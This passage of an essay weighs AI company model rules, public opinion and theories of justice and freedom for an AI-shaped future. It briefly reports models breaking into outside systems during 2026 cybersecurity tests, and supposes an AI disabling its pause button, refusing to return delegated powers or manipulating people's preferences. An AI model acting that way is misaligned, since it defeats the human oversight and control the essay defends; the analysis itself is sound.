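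Restricting access is safer against such attacks, but it makes everyone depend on whoever decides who gets access. A compromise would be to restrict a model's dangerous abilities but not its benefits. People can receive a vaccine without knowing how to design a virus, but they need some assurance that those who do know aren't using that knowledge against them. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help provide it if they reported to the public or to parliament as well as to the company. OpenAI's ceiling might also help, because if nobody were allowed to build a model beyond a certain level, fewer secrets would be dangerous enough to restrict. Inspectors would still need to find out whether anyone had gone further.

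### The companies' instructions to their models

Some of these companies have also written documents that set out how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight, and for now ranks this above Claude's broader ethical judgement. It also wants Claude to refuse, as some soldiers and officials have, to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The company expects to let AI act more independently as trust grows. But it regards giving AI high-stakes power that people can't take back as a much bigger step, and would like to avoid it for now.

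OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on an order of authority. OpenAI's rules outrank the instructions of a business that builds on its models, and those instructions outrank a user's. OpenAI states that humanity should control how people use AI and how AI's behaviour develops. It forbids its models to pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than get round the rules to complete it.

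All three approaches are meant to stop an AI from taking power for itself, but they differ more when a person wants to use the AI to take power. If a president replaced his officials with perfectly obedient AI, the government would be under human control in the narrowest sense, because one human would control everything. Anthropic's rule against helping with illegitimate power grabs addresses this most directly, but it requires Claude to judge which uses of power are legitimate, and people sincerely disagree about that after a disputed election. Owners also have a little less control over an AI that can refuse their orders.

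Each company can revise its document and retrain its model, so none of these documents binds a company as a constitution binds a government. A company may also fail to make its model behave as the document describes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, although neither company wanted them to. The arrangement would be stronger if outside evaluators could test whether a model followed its published rules and the company had to give public notice before changing them.

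### What the public might accept

The public has had little part in this. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, but as Obsolete points out, the company decided what to do with their answers. In a February interview, Amodei suggested that representative governments might contribute to the constitution one day, but not yet, because legislation is slow.

In a column for *The New York Times*, Ezra Klein asks whether Americans would press a red button that made China far more powerful than the United States. In return, they would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work, but they could never get their power back. Klein points out that people who promise an AI utopia are offering something similar, with AI in China's place.

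Many Americans would probably refuse, partly because they distrust China's government. An AI would have no national rivalry with them, so the comparison may make the bargain look worse than it is. But it does separate wealth from control, which many questions about AI don't. Castro reports broad public support for greater oversight of AI, but people could want that whether or not they would let an AI make government decisions. She also cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey on data centres, in which 57% of Americans opposed building one in their community, 14% were comfortable with one nearby, and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. These views don't show whether people would want an AI to govern, since someone could oppose a local data centre and still prefer an AI to the current Congress.

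Answers about government would also depend heavily on the wording. Asked "Should AI make government decisions?", one person might picture an AI president and another a faster passport office. A better survey would ask separately about deciding a disability claim, setting a tax rate and starting a war. It would also ask whether each answer would change if the AI made half as many mistakes as officials, if an elected person could overrule it, or if the decision to use it were permanent. Someone who accepted the AI only when people could overrule it would want its help but would not accept handing decisions over to it.

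Politicians have begun to take positions. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, told Axios that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Such statements may make it harder for a government to announce that it is handing decisions to AI. They would have less effect on a gradual handover, in which voters who agree with Moore can still buy from the company with the lowest prices without learning that no human runs it.

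## What theories of justice and freedom say about the cases

Intentions are a poor guide to whether an arrangement is acceptable. Customers who choose the company with the lowest prices don't intend to end human government, and OpenAI didn't intend GPT-4o to rank nationalities. The table therefore compares the eight cases by how each would affect people.

| Case | Who selects | Criterion | Who may miss out | Freedoms that remain | Can people reverse it? |
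|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The AI, using its model of everyone's wishes | Agreement among better-informed wishes | Animals, and a minority that most people dislike | Probably many options, but no deciding vote | By veto before launch; afterwards only if extrapolated wishes agree |
| Misaligned AI that spares some people | The AI | Whatever it cares about, needs or gets paid for | Possibly almost everyone | Whatever it allows | No |
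| Automated economy | Owners, and governments that tax them | Ownership and citizenship | People without capital, especially abroad | Legal rights, with less power to defend them | Yes at first, then less easily |
| Language models' rankings | Nobody on purpose | Nationality, race, sex, even wording | Low-ranked groups, when a good is scarce | All of them, while people make the decisions | Yes, by retraining or replacing the model |
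| AI trained to share money or power | Designers, through the goal they set | Expected votes, or a measure of power | Outvoted minorities | Depends on the goal | Yes in experiments; an AI that maximised power might disable its pause button |
| The Culture | The Minds | Kindness, and the needs of their research | Earth and other outsiders | Nearly all options, and votes that the Minds respect | Only if the Minds agree |
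| Many communities under one AI | Communities, and the AI at the centre | Whether a community wants someone | Unwanted people, and those who can't really leave | Choice of community, local self-government | Membership yes, the centre perhaps not |
| 2026 dispute | Companies, governments and customers | Cost, and rules about access | People without access or influence | All of them for now | Yes, while people keep the necessary skills |

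The arrangements that treat people best aren't always the easiest to correct. GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities is indefensible, but a hospital could stop using the model tomorrow. The Culture gives its citizens almost anything they could want, but they could do nothing if the Minds turned against them. Theories of justice mostly help to judge the criterion for favouring some people and who misses out, while theories of freedom help to judge what people can still do and what they can reverse.

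### A hundred people and two plans

Suppose each of a hundred people has 10 units of welfare, a measure of how well a person's life goes. Plan A gives ten of them 100 more units each. Plan B gives everyone 8 more.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 1,000 | 800 | A |
| Sum of the square roots of people's welfare | about 389 | about 424 | B |
| Lowest position | 10 | 18 | B |
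| What each person can expect if A's winners are drawn by lot | 20 | 18 | A |
| Sum of the square roots of those expectations | about 447 | about 424 | A |

A utilitarian chooses plan A because it produces the largest total welfare, although ninety people gain nothing from it. An extra $1,000 helps a poor person more than a rich one, but the philosopher Derek Parfit points out in *Equality or Priority?* that units of welfare already account for this, because each stands for roughly the same benefit whoever receives it.

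A prioritarian thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual calculation, which converts each person's welfare using a curve that rises more and more slowly, then adds up the results. If the curve is the square root, raising someone from 10 units to 18 adds about 1.08 to the sum, while raising someone from 102 to 110 adds only 0.39, so the calculation favours plan B. A prioritarian who uses a curve closer to a straight line could still choose plan A. Raising welfare to the power of 0.9, instead of 0.5, favours A by about 1,402 to 1,348.

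Sufficientarians care most about people who don't have enough. If enough means 15 units, plan A leaves ninety people short and plan B leaves none. If it means 9, everyone has enough already. Adler and colleagues treat the threshold as a kind of poverty line that doesn't rise when other people get richer. On that approach, a world where everyone had food, housing and ordinary medicine might be acceptable even if a few people lived for 1,400 years and the rest for 80.

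Egalitarians object to the gap itself. Some think it is inherently bad that some people are worse off than others. They have to accept that destroying a cure only ten people could have would make the world better in one respect. Parfit called this problem the levelling-down objection. Other egalitarians object only to injustice, which requires that somebody has acted wrongly.

Parfit tests these reasons on a world where half of humanity is at 100 units, the other half is at 200, and neither half knows about the other. The inequality can't cause envy or give anyone power over anyone else, so anyone who still objects to it probably thinks inequality is bad in itself. Earth in 1977 was similarly unaware of the Culture, but the crew of the *Arbitrary* knew about Earth and could have helped, so even an egalitarian who cares only about injustice may object to that case.

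*Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes two principles proposed by the philosopher John Rawls. The first is that everyone should have the same basic liberties. The second is that inequalities are acceptable only if they are attached to positions open to all on fair terms and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The last condition favours plan B, which raises the lowest position from 10 to 18.

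Rawls's condition would also demand a lot from the owners of an automated economy. In the ten-person economy, a 10% public stake in capital gave each non-owner an income of 11.8. If a 50% stake didn't reduce output, it would give each of them 51. The condition would require that stake, and a larger one if it helped the worst-off more. Nozick would object that the capital already belongs to someone, so it isn't society's to distribute.

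*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) applies Rawls's idea to alignment. On a strong version, an AI would count as aligned only if it benefited the world's worst-off people, so one that served only 500 shareholders would not qualify, however well it served them.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls asked which principles people would choose for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it. He expected them to choose the principles that make the worst position as good as possible, a strategy called maximin. The economist John Harsanyi expected them to choose the principles with the highest average. Rawls's chooser would take plan B, and Harsanyi's would take plan A, because an equal chance of being any of the hundred people is worth 20 units under A and 18 under B.

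According to *Breaking the Legend* (2010), maximin makes sense when people don't know the odds, the position it guarantees is good enough, and the worst positions under the alternatives are unacceptable. Plan A meets these conditions poorly, because the odds are known to be one in ten and the losers stay where they started. The launch of a superintelligence meets them much better, because nobody knows the odds and the worst outcome is death.

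In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested what people choose in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four and could earn a bonus by harvesting trees in one of four fields, which ranged from sparse to dense. The other three players were computer programs, although most participants thought they were human.

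Each participant decided whether an AI assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, which field they had before they decided, while the others decided behind the veil.

People behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged more often than people who knew their field. Their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high in the first study and 2.6 times as high in the much larger second study. If half of the people who knew their field had chosen to help, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did. The odds were 2.2 times as high when people played a live version of the game, and 4.5 times as high when they knew that the other players were bots.

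The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the two options with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant effect. Google DeepMind, where most of the researchers worked, nevertheless said in its summary (2023) that the pattern appeared consistently in all five versions.

The researchers then gave participants a new field at random and asked them to choose again. For some, repeating their first choice would now mean a smaller harvest. Among these people in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil did so again, compared with 30% of those who had made that choice knowing their field. Most people who had chosen to maximise the harvest switched once that choice no longer suited them, whether or not they had been behind the veil. This is some evidence that the veil produces choices people will stand by, but the extra round was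 hypothetical, so participants didn't lose anything by repeating their choice.

Weidinger and colleagues also asked people to explain their choices. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5%. This suggests that people weren't just protecting themselves in case they got a bad field. But they gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that choice fair.

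The largest harvesting bonus was £1.50, and the participants had only two options. They couldn't choose the largest harvest that still guaranteed everyone a minimum, although earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues had found support for principles of this kind. In our example of a hundred people, a minimum of 15 units would rule out plan A, but a minimum of 10 would allow it.

Later work has applied the veil of ignorance to other settings. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, 2023) applies it to self-driving cars. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) adapts an experiment by Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer for groups of AI agents. In the original, people ranked four principles: the highest minimum income, the highest average, the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and the highest average with a cap on inequality. They also chose principles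 with real money at stake before a draw put them in one of five income classes. Neither later study repeats the tree-harvesting game.

People may favour the worst-off even without a veil of ignorance. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, participants chose whether to harm one person or a group. On average, they chose the group on 59% of trials, which caused more harm in total but spared the one person a much larger share than each group member received.

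The veil of ignorance protects only those whom the person choosing imagines she might be. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) warns that AIs using the same thought experiment might leave humans out, just as people rarely consider that they could turn out to be cows.

### Before or after the draw

Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think an action is right if it can be justified to each person. Rüger explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) that contractualists compare individual complaints one at a time, without adding them up. A contractualist would therefore save one woman from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of people a mild headache.

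The choice between the two plans still depends on what a contractualist considers. If everyone knows who plan A's ten winners will be, each of the ten would lose 92 units under plan B, while each of the others would lose only 8 under plan A. A contractualist who considers only the size of the loss has to choose A. To choose B, she must also give weight to how badly off people would be.

Contractualists disagree more sharply when a draw decides who the winners are. Before the draw, each person can expect 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20 units from plan A, but only 18 from plan B. Contractualists who judge at that point can tell each loser that plan A was the better choice for her at the time. Judging afterwards favours plan B, because plan A leaves ninety people with 10 units when they could have had 18, whereas under plan B no draw takes place, so nobody can show that she would have won.

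Johann Frick defends judging a policy by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10 units, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Frick would use it, although about a thousand children would die. Scanlon originally judged such cases by their outcomes but has since changed his mind, crediting Frick.

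Rüger replies that Frick's approach depends too much on what people happen not to know. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. You must let him either fire at the weak box, killing the hostage inside, or fire at the other 25, permanently disfiguring those hostages and leaving each with 9.5 units of wellbeing instead of 10. If you can see who is in the weak box, both approaches favour saving that person. If the glass is opaque, each hostage can expect about 9.62 units if the villain fires at the weak box and 9.52 if he fires at the others, so judging beforehand favours the killing. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should matter, and I think most people would agree with him.

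The same objection applies to language models that choose between patients. If a hospital adopts a model before anyone has tested it for bias, patients may seem to have equal chances, yet the model may already be certain to pass over one kind of patient. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, not for ignorance about who will lose. On that view, a properly random draw for a cure could be fair, but a choice made by an untested model with a hidden bias would not count as such a draw.

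Even a fair draw may leave the winners owing something to the losers. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging useful but risky practices beforehand can't explain why their victims should get compensation. If welfare were easy to transfer, compensation would settle the choice between the plans, because each of plan A's winners could give up 81 units. That would leave each winner with 29 and everyone else with 19, all better off than under plan B. People can sometimes share money this way, but they can't divide a cure that only works whole.

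Prioritarians have the same disagreement. Applying the square root to what people can expect favours plan A, while applying it to what they end up with favours plan B. Adler and colleagues develop the version based on outcomes, and point out that it can require rejecting a gamble that improves everyone's prospects.

### When scarcity can justify selection

The case for a lottery is strongest when there isn't enough for everyone. Parfit suggests that fairness may then require giving everyone an equal chance of getting a good that can't be divided. According to *From principles to practice*, people also commonly appeal to merit, need and equality when goods are limited. These principles can favour different patients. A lottery avoids ranking the patients, but may give the only dose to someone who could safely have waited.

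If there are 800 million doses of a cure for eight billion people, 7.2 billion have to wait, but the shortage doesn't explain why they should be the poorest 7.2 billion. *COVID-19 double jeopardy* argues that better preparation and higher production couldn't fully solve the problem of allocating medical resources in the pandemic, and that solving it also required a commitment to social justice.

Suppose that automated factories make 100 million doses of the cure for ageing in the first year and double their output every year. They will have made 6.3 billion doses by the end of the sixth year and enough for everyone during the seventh. Until then, a society could draw lots for places in the queue or start with the people least likely to survive the wait. By the eighth year the shortage is over, so a company that still sells only to the richest tenth of humanity is choosing to exclude the rest.

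Rawls held that the question of justice doesn't arise when nobody can alter a situation, and nobody has ever been able to alter ageing. If a cheap cure existed, someone could then be responsible for deaths from ageing.

Other reasons for restricting the cure might remain, but they justify less. Testing for side effects can justify only a delay. Overcrowding is a much stronger reason to build more homes or have fewer children than to let nine-tenths of humanity die. The cost of developing the cure might justify a high price for a few years, but not for ever.

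AI could make enough of a cure for everyone, but it can't make everything plentiful. There is only so much land on Earth, a country can't have two conflicting tax laws at once, and not everyone can have the final say.

### Pettit's theory of freedom

Pettit's theory concerns people who are subject to someone else's final say. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), he traces this concern from Rome to the American colonists, who may have paid only a penny in tax to London. They objected that a government with the power to take one penny could also take their last penny.

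The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current *Republicanism* entry adds two examples that help in thinking about a benevolent AI. A slave who learns to read his master's moods will suffer less interference, but it would be strange to say he is becoming freer. A colony may have more laws after independence than it had under a neglectful empire, yet most people would say it has gained freedom. Like the slave, people who learned to please a ruling AI might live more comfortably without becoming any freer.

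Republicans disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Some think power isn't arbitrary if publicly known rules reliably control it. Others think the people subject to the power must control it themselves. Human governments usually meet both conditions or neither, but a superintelligence could meet the first without the second. Williamson's humanoids follow a known directive without exception, so they might not dominate anyone on the first account, even though they forbid people to drive, but they dominate everyone on the second. The encyclopedia uses the example of a community with strict public rules for every detail of life to suggest that people value being left alone as well as being free from arbitrary power.

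In Pettit's example of control, Andrea gives Bob the key to a cupboard of alcohol and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight without dominating her, because he is following her instructions and she can end the arrangement tomorrow. A country could likewise give an AI limited powers without being dominated, such as the power to block any declaration of war for 24 hours, as long as people could later take those powers back. If the AI could refuse to give them back, it would dominate the country.

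Pettit lists the safeguards that republican thinkers have traditionally relied on together: a constitution, representatives for rival interests, limited terms of office, general laws that also bind the lawmakers, divided powers, public reasons that people can challenge, and citizens who watch the government. A superintelligence could probably write clear laws and explain its decisions better than any ministry. Limited terms and divided powers would be much harder to arrange, because someone would need the power to make it step down.

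The encyclopedia also answers the argument about parents that Luck borrowed. Family life may be valuable as a whole even if some parts of it are not. Children's rights reduced parents' arbitrary power, and most people think that was an improvement. Likewise, a benevolent AI might do a great deal of good, but people would still have reason to want as much control over it as they could get without losing those benefits.

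Private power can threaten freedom too. Someone who can't meet her basic needs may have to put up with an exploitative employer or depend on charity. Government aid can create a similar dependence if officials decide who deserves it, so some republicans favour an unconditional basic income.

Democratic legitimacy concerns whether an authority has the right to decide, even if it decides well. Most contemporary republican theorists want citizens to be able to contest decisions, but don't require every law to express the will of the people. For citizens to contest decisions, officials must give public reasons, everyone must have an equal opportunity to object, and an impartial body must hear the objections.

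An AI that decided disability claims could meet these conditions if a human tribunal could overturn its decisions. An appeal to another copy of the same AI would probably produce the same decision.

### Rights that goods cannot make up for

Economists often assume that enough of one good can make up for the loss of another. The second fundamental theorem of welfare economics makes this assumption attractive. According to the theorem, under certain conditions, a society can reach any efficient distribution by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. A distribution is efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

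Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that money and trade may not be enough if people have "non-fungible" autonomy rights. Let *x* be a person's goods, *a* her present rights, and *a*′ her rights after one of them changes. The right is non-fungible if there is no payment *τ* that would make her indifferent between

(*x*, *a*) and (*x* + *τ*, *a*′).

Suppose the bus driver's vote is worth $50,000 to her. An AI government could take it away, pay her $50,000 and leave her no worse off. But if the vote is non-fungible, no amount of money could make up for losing it. Perrier proves that in that case, prices and payments alone can't produce a distribution that depends on her having the vote. Some institution has to protect it directly.

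An AI could also change what a person wants. In Perrier's model, the usual argument for markets fails if someone manipulates a person's preferences after she receives her money but before she trades, because the outcome may no longer be the one the payments were meant to achieve. Perrier's earlier paper on the first welfare theorem, which has the same main title, *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), makes people's welfare depend partly on whether they chose freely. Satisfying a wish that an AI planted in someone is then not equivalent to satisfying a wish of her own.

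These results assume that such rights exist and are not evidence that they do. A woman with a fatal illness might gladly exchange her vote for a cure, in which case some quantity of goods would make up for losing it. The case for protecting the vote is stronger for a whole electorate. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so each person might sell hers for $100 and assume that others will keep theirs. If everyone does this, the country will have sold its self-government for $100 per person, a price few people would have accepted as a joint decision. A ban on selling votes can therefore benefit even people who would have sold theirs.

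### When fairness conflicts with self-government

People who govern themselves can still treat one another unfairly. Suppose the hundred people are choosing between plan B, which would give everyone 18 units, and a plan C, which would give ninety of them 19 units and the other ten 1 unit each. Plan C has a lower total (1,720 against 1,800) and a lower sum of square roots (about 402 against 424), and it leaves the worst-off with far less. Even if a draw decided who got what, each person could expect only 17.2 units. Utilitarians, prioritarians, Rawlsians and contractualists therefore all have reason to reject plan C. But if the ninety know who they are and vote selfishly, plan C wins by 90 votes to 10.

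An AI that imposed plan B would produce a fairer distribution, but the hundred people would no longer be governing themselves. Constitutional rights are a partial solution, because they can stop a majority from ruining a minority without giving anyone unlimited power. Rawls also wouldn't let the AI take away people's political liberties to make the poorest richer, since he gives basic liberties priority over economic gains.

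The conflict is harder to resolve between countries. A rich country's citizens could vote unanimously to keep the income from its AI companies, and the world's poorest people would have no vote. To ensure they benefited, somebody would have to overrule the country or give outsiders a say in its decisions. An early agreement to share the gains could avoid this, if countries kept to it after learning which of them had gained the most.

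In the veil-of-ignorance experiments, one participant chose for the whole group, and most of those behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged. A fair-minded dictator might make the same choice, so the experiments don't support letting an AI use the veil in place of voters and legislators, though they do support using it to help those people think about fairness.

### Questions for any proposal

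Anyone evaluating a distribution first has to decide who counts. Perrier's model sorts AI systems into tools, delegates that act for somebody else, and beings whose own welfare matters, and a distribution that is efficient under one classification may not be efficient under another. Who counts besides AI systems matters just as much, because a proposal that makes every citizen better off may look very different once the evaluation includes foreigners, babies and animals.

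The next question is who consented, and to what. Agreeing to a lottery before knowing the result carries some weight if people could have refused. An imaginary person's choice behind a veil of ignorance isn't anyone's consent, and neither is a prediction of what people would want if they knew more.

People who object to a decision must also be able to appeal to a body that can overrule the AI, and they must be able to understand the decision well enough to challenge it. If nobody won an appeal in ten years, the AI might be making no mistakes, or the appeals might be a formality. Independent investigators would have to re-examine a sample of cases to find out which.

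The evaluation should also check who could really leave without losing their income or medicine.

Finally, anyone evaluating these cases has to ask what people could undo, and how quickly. A government can change a tax next year. A hospital can replace a biased model, but it can't bring back the patients who died waiting for a kidney. When it isn't clear which of two plans is fairer, people have a reason to choose the one they can still change. They can also test whether a decision is reversible before they need to reverse it. For example, a ministry that relies on AI could switch it off for a month each year and have its staff write the budget themselves.
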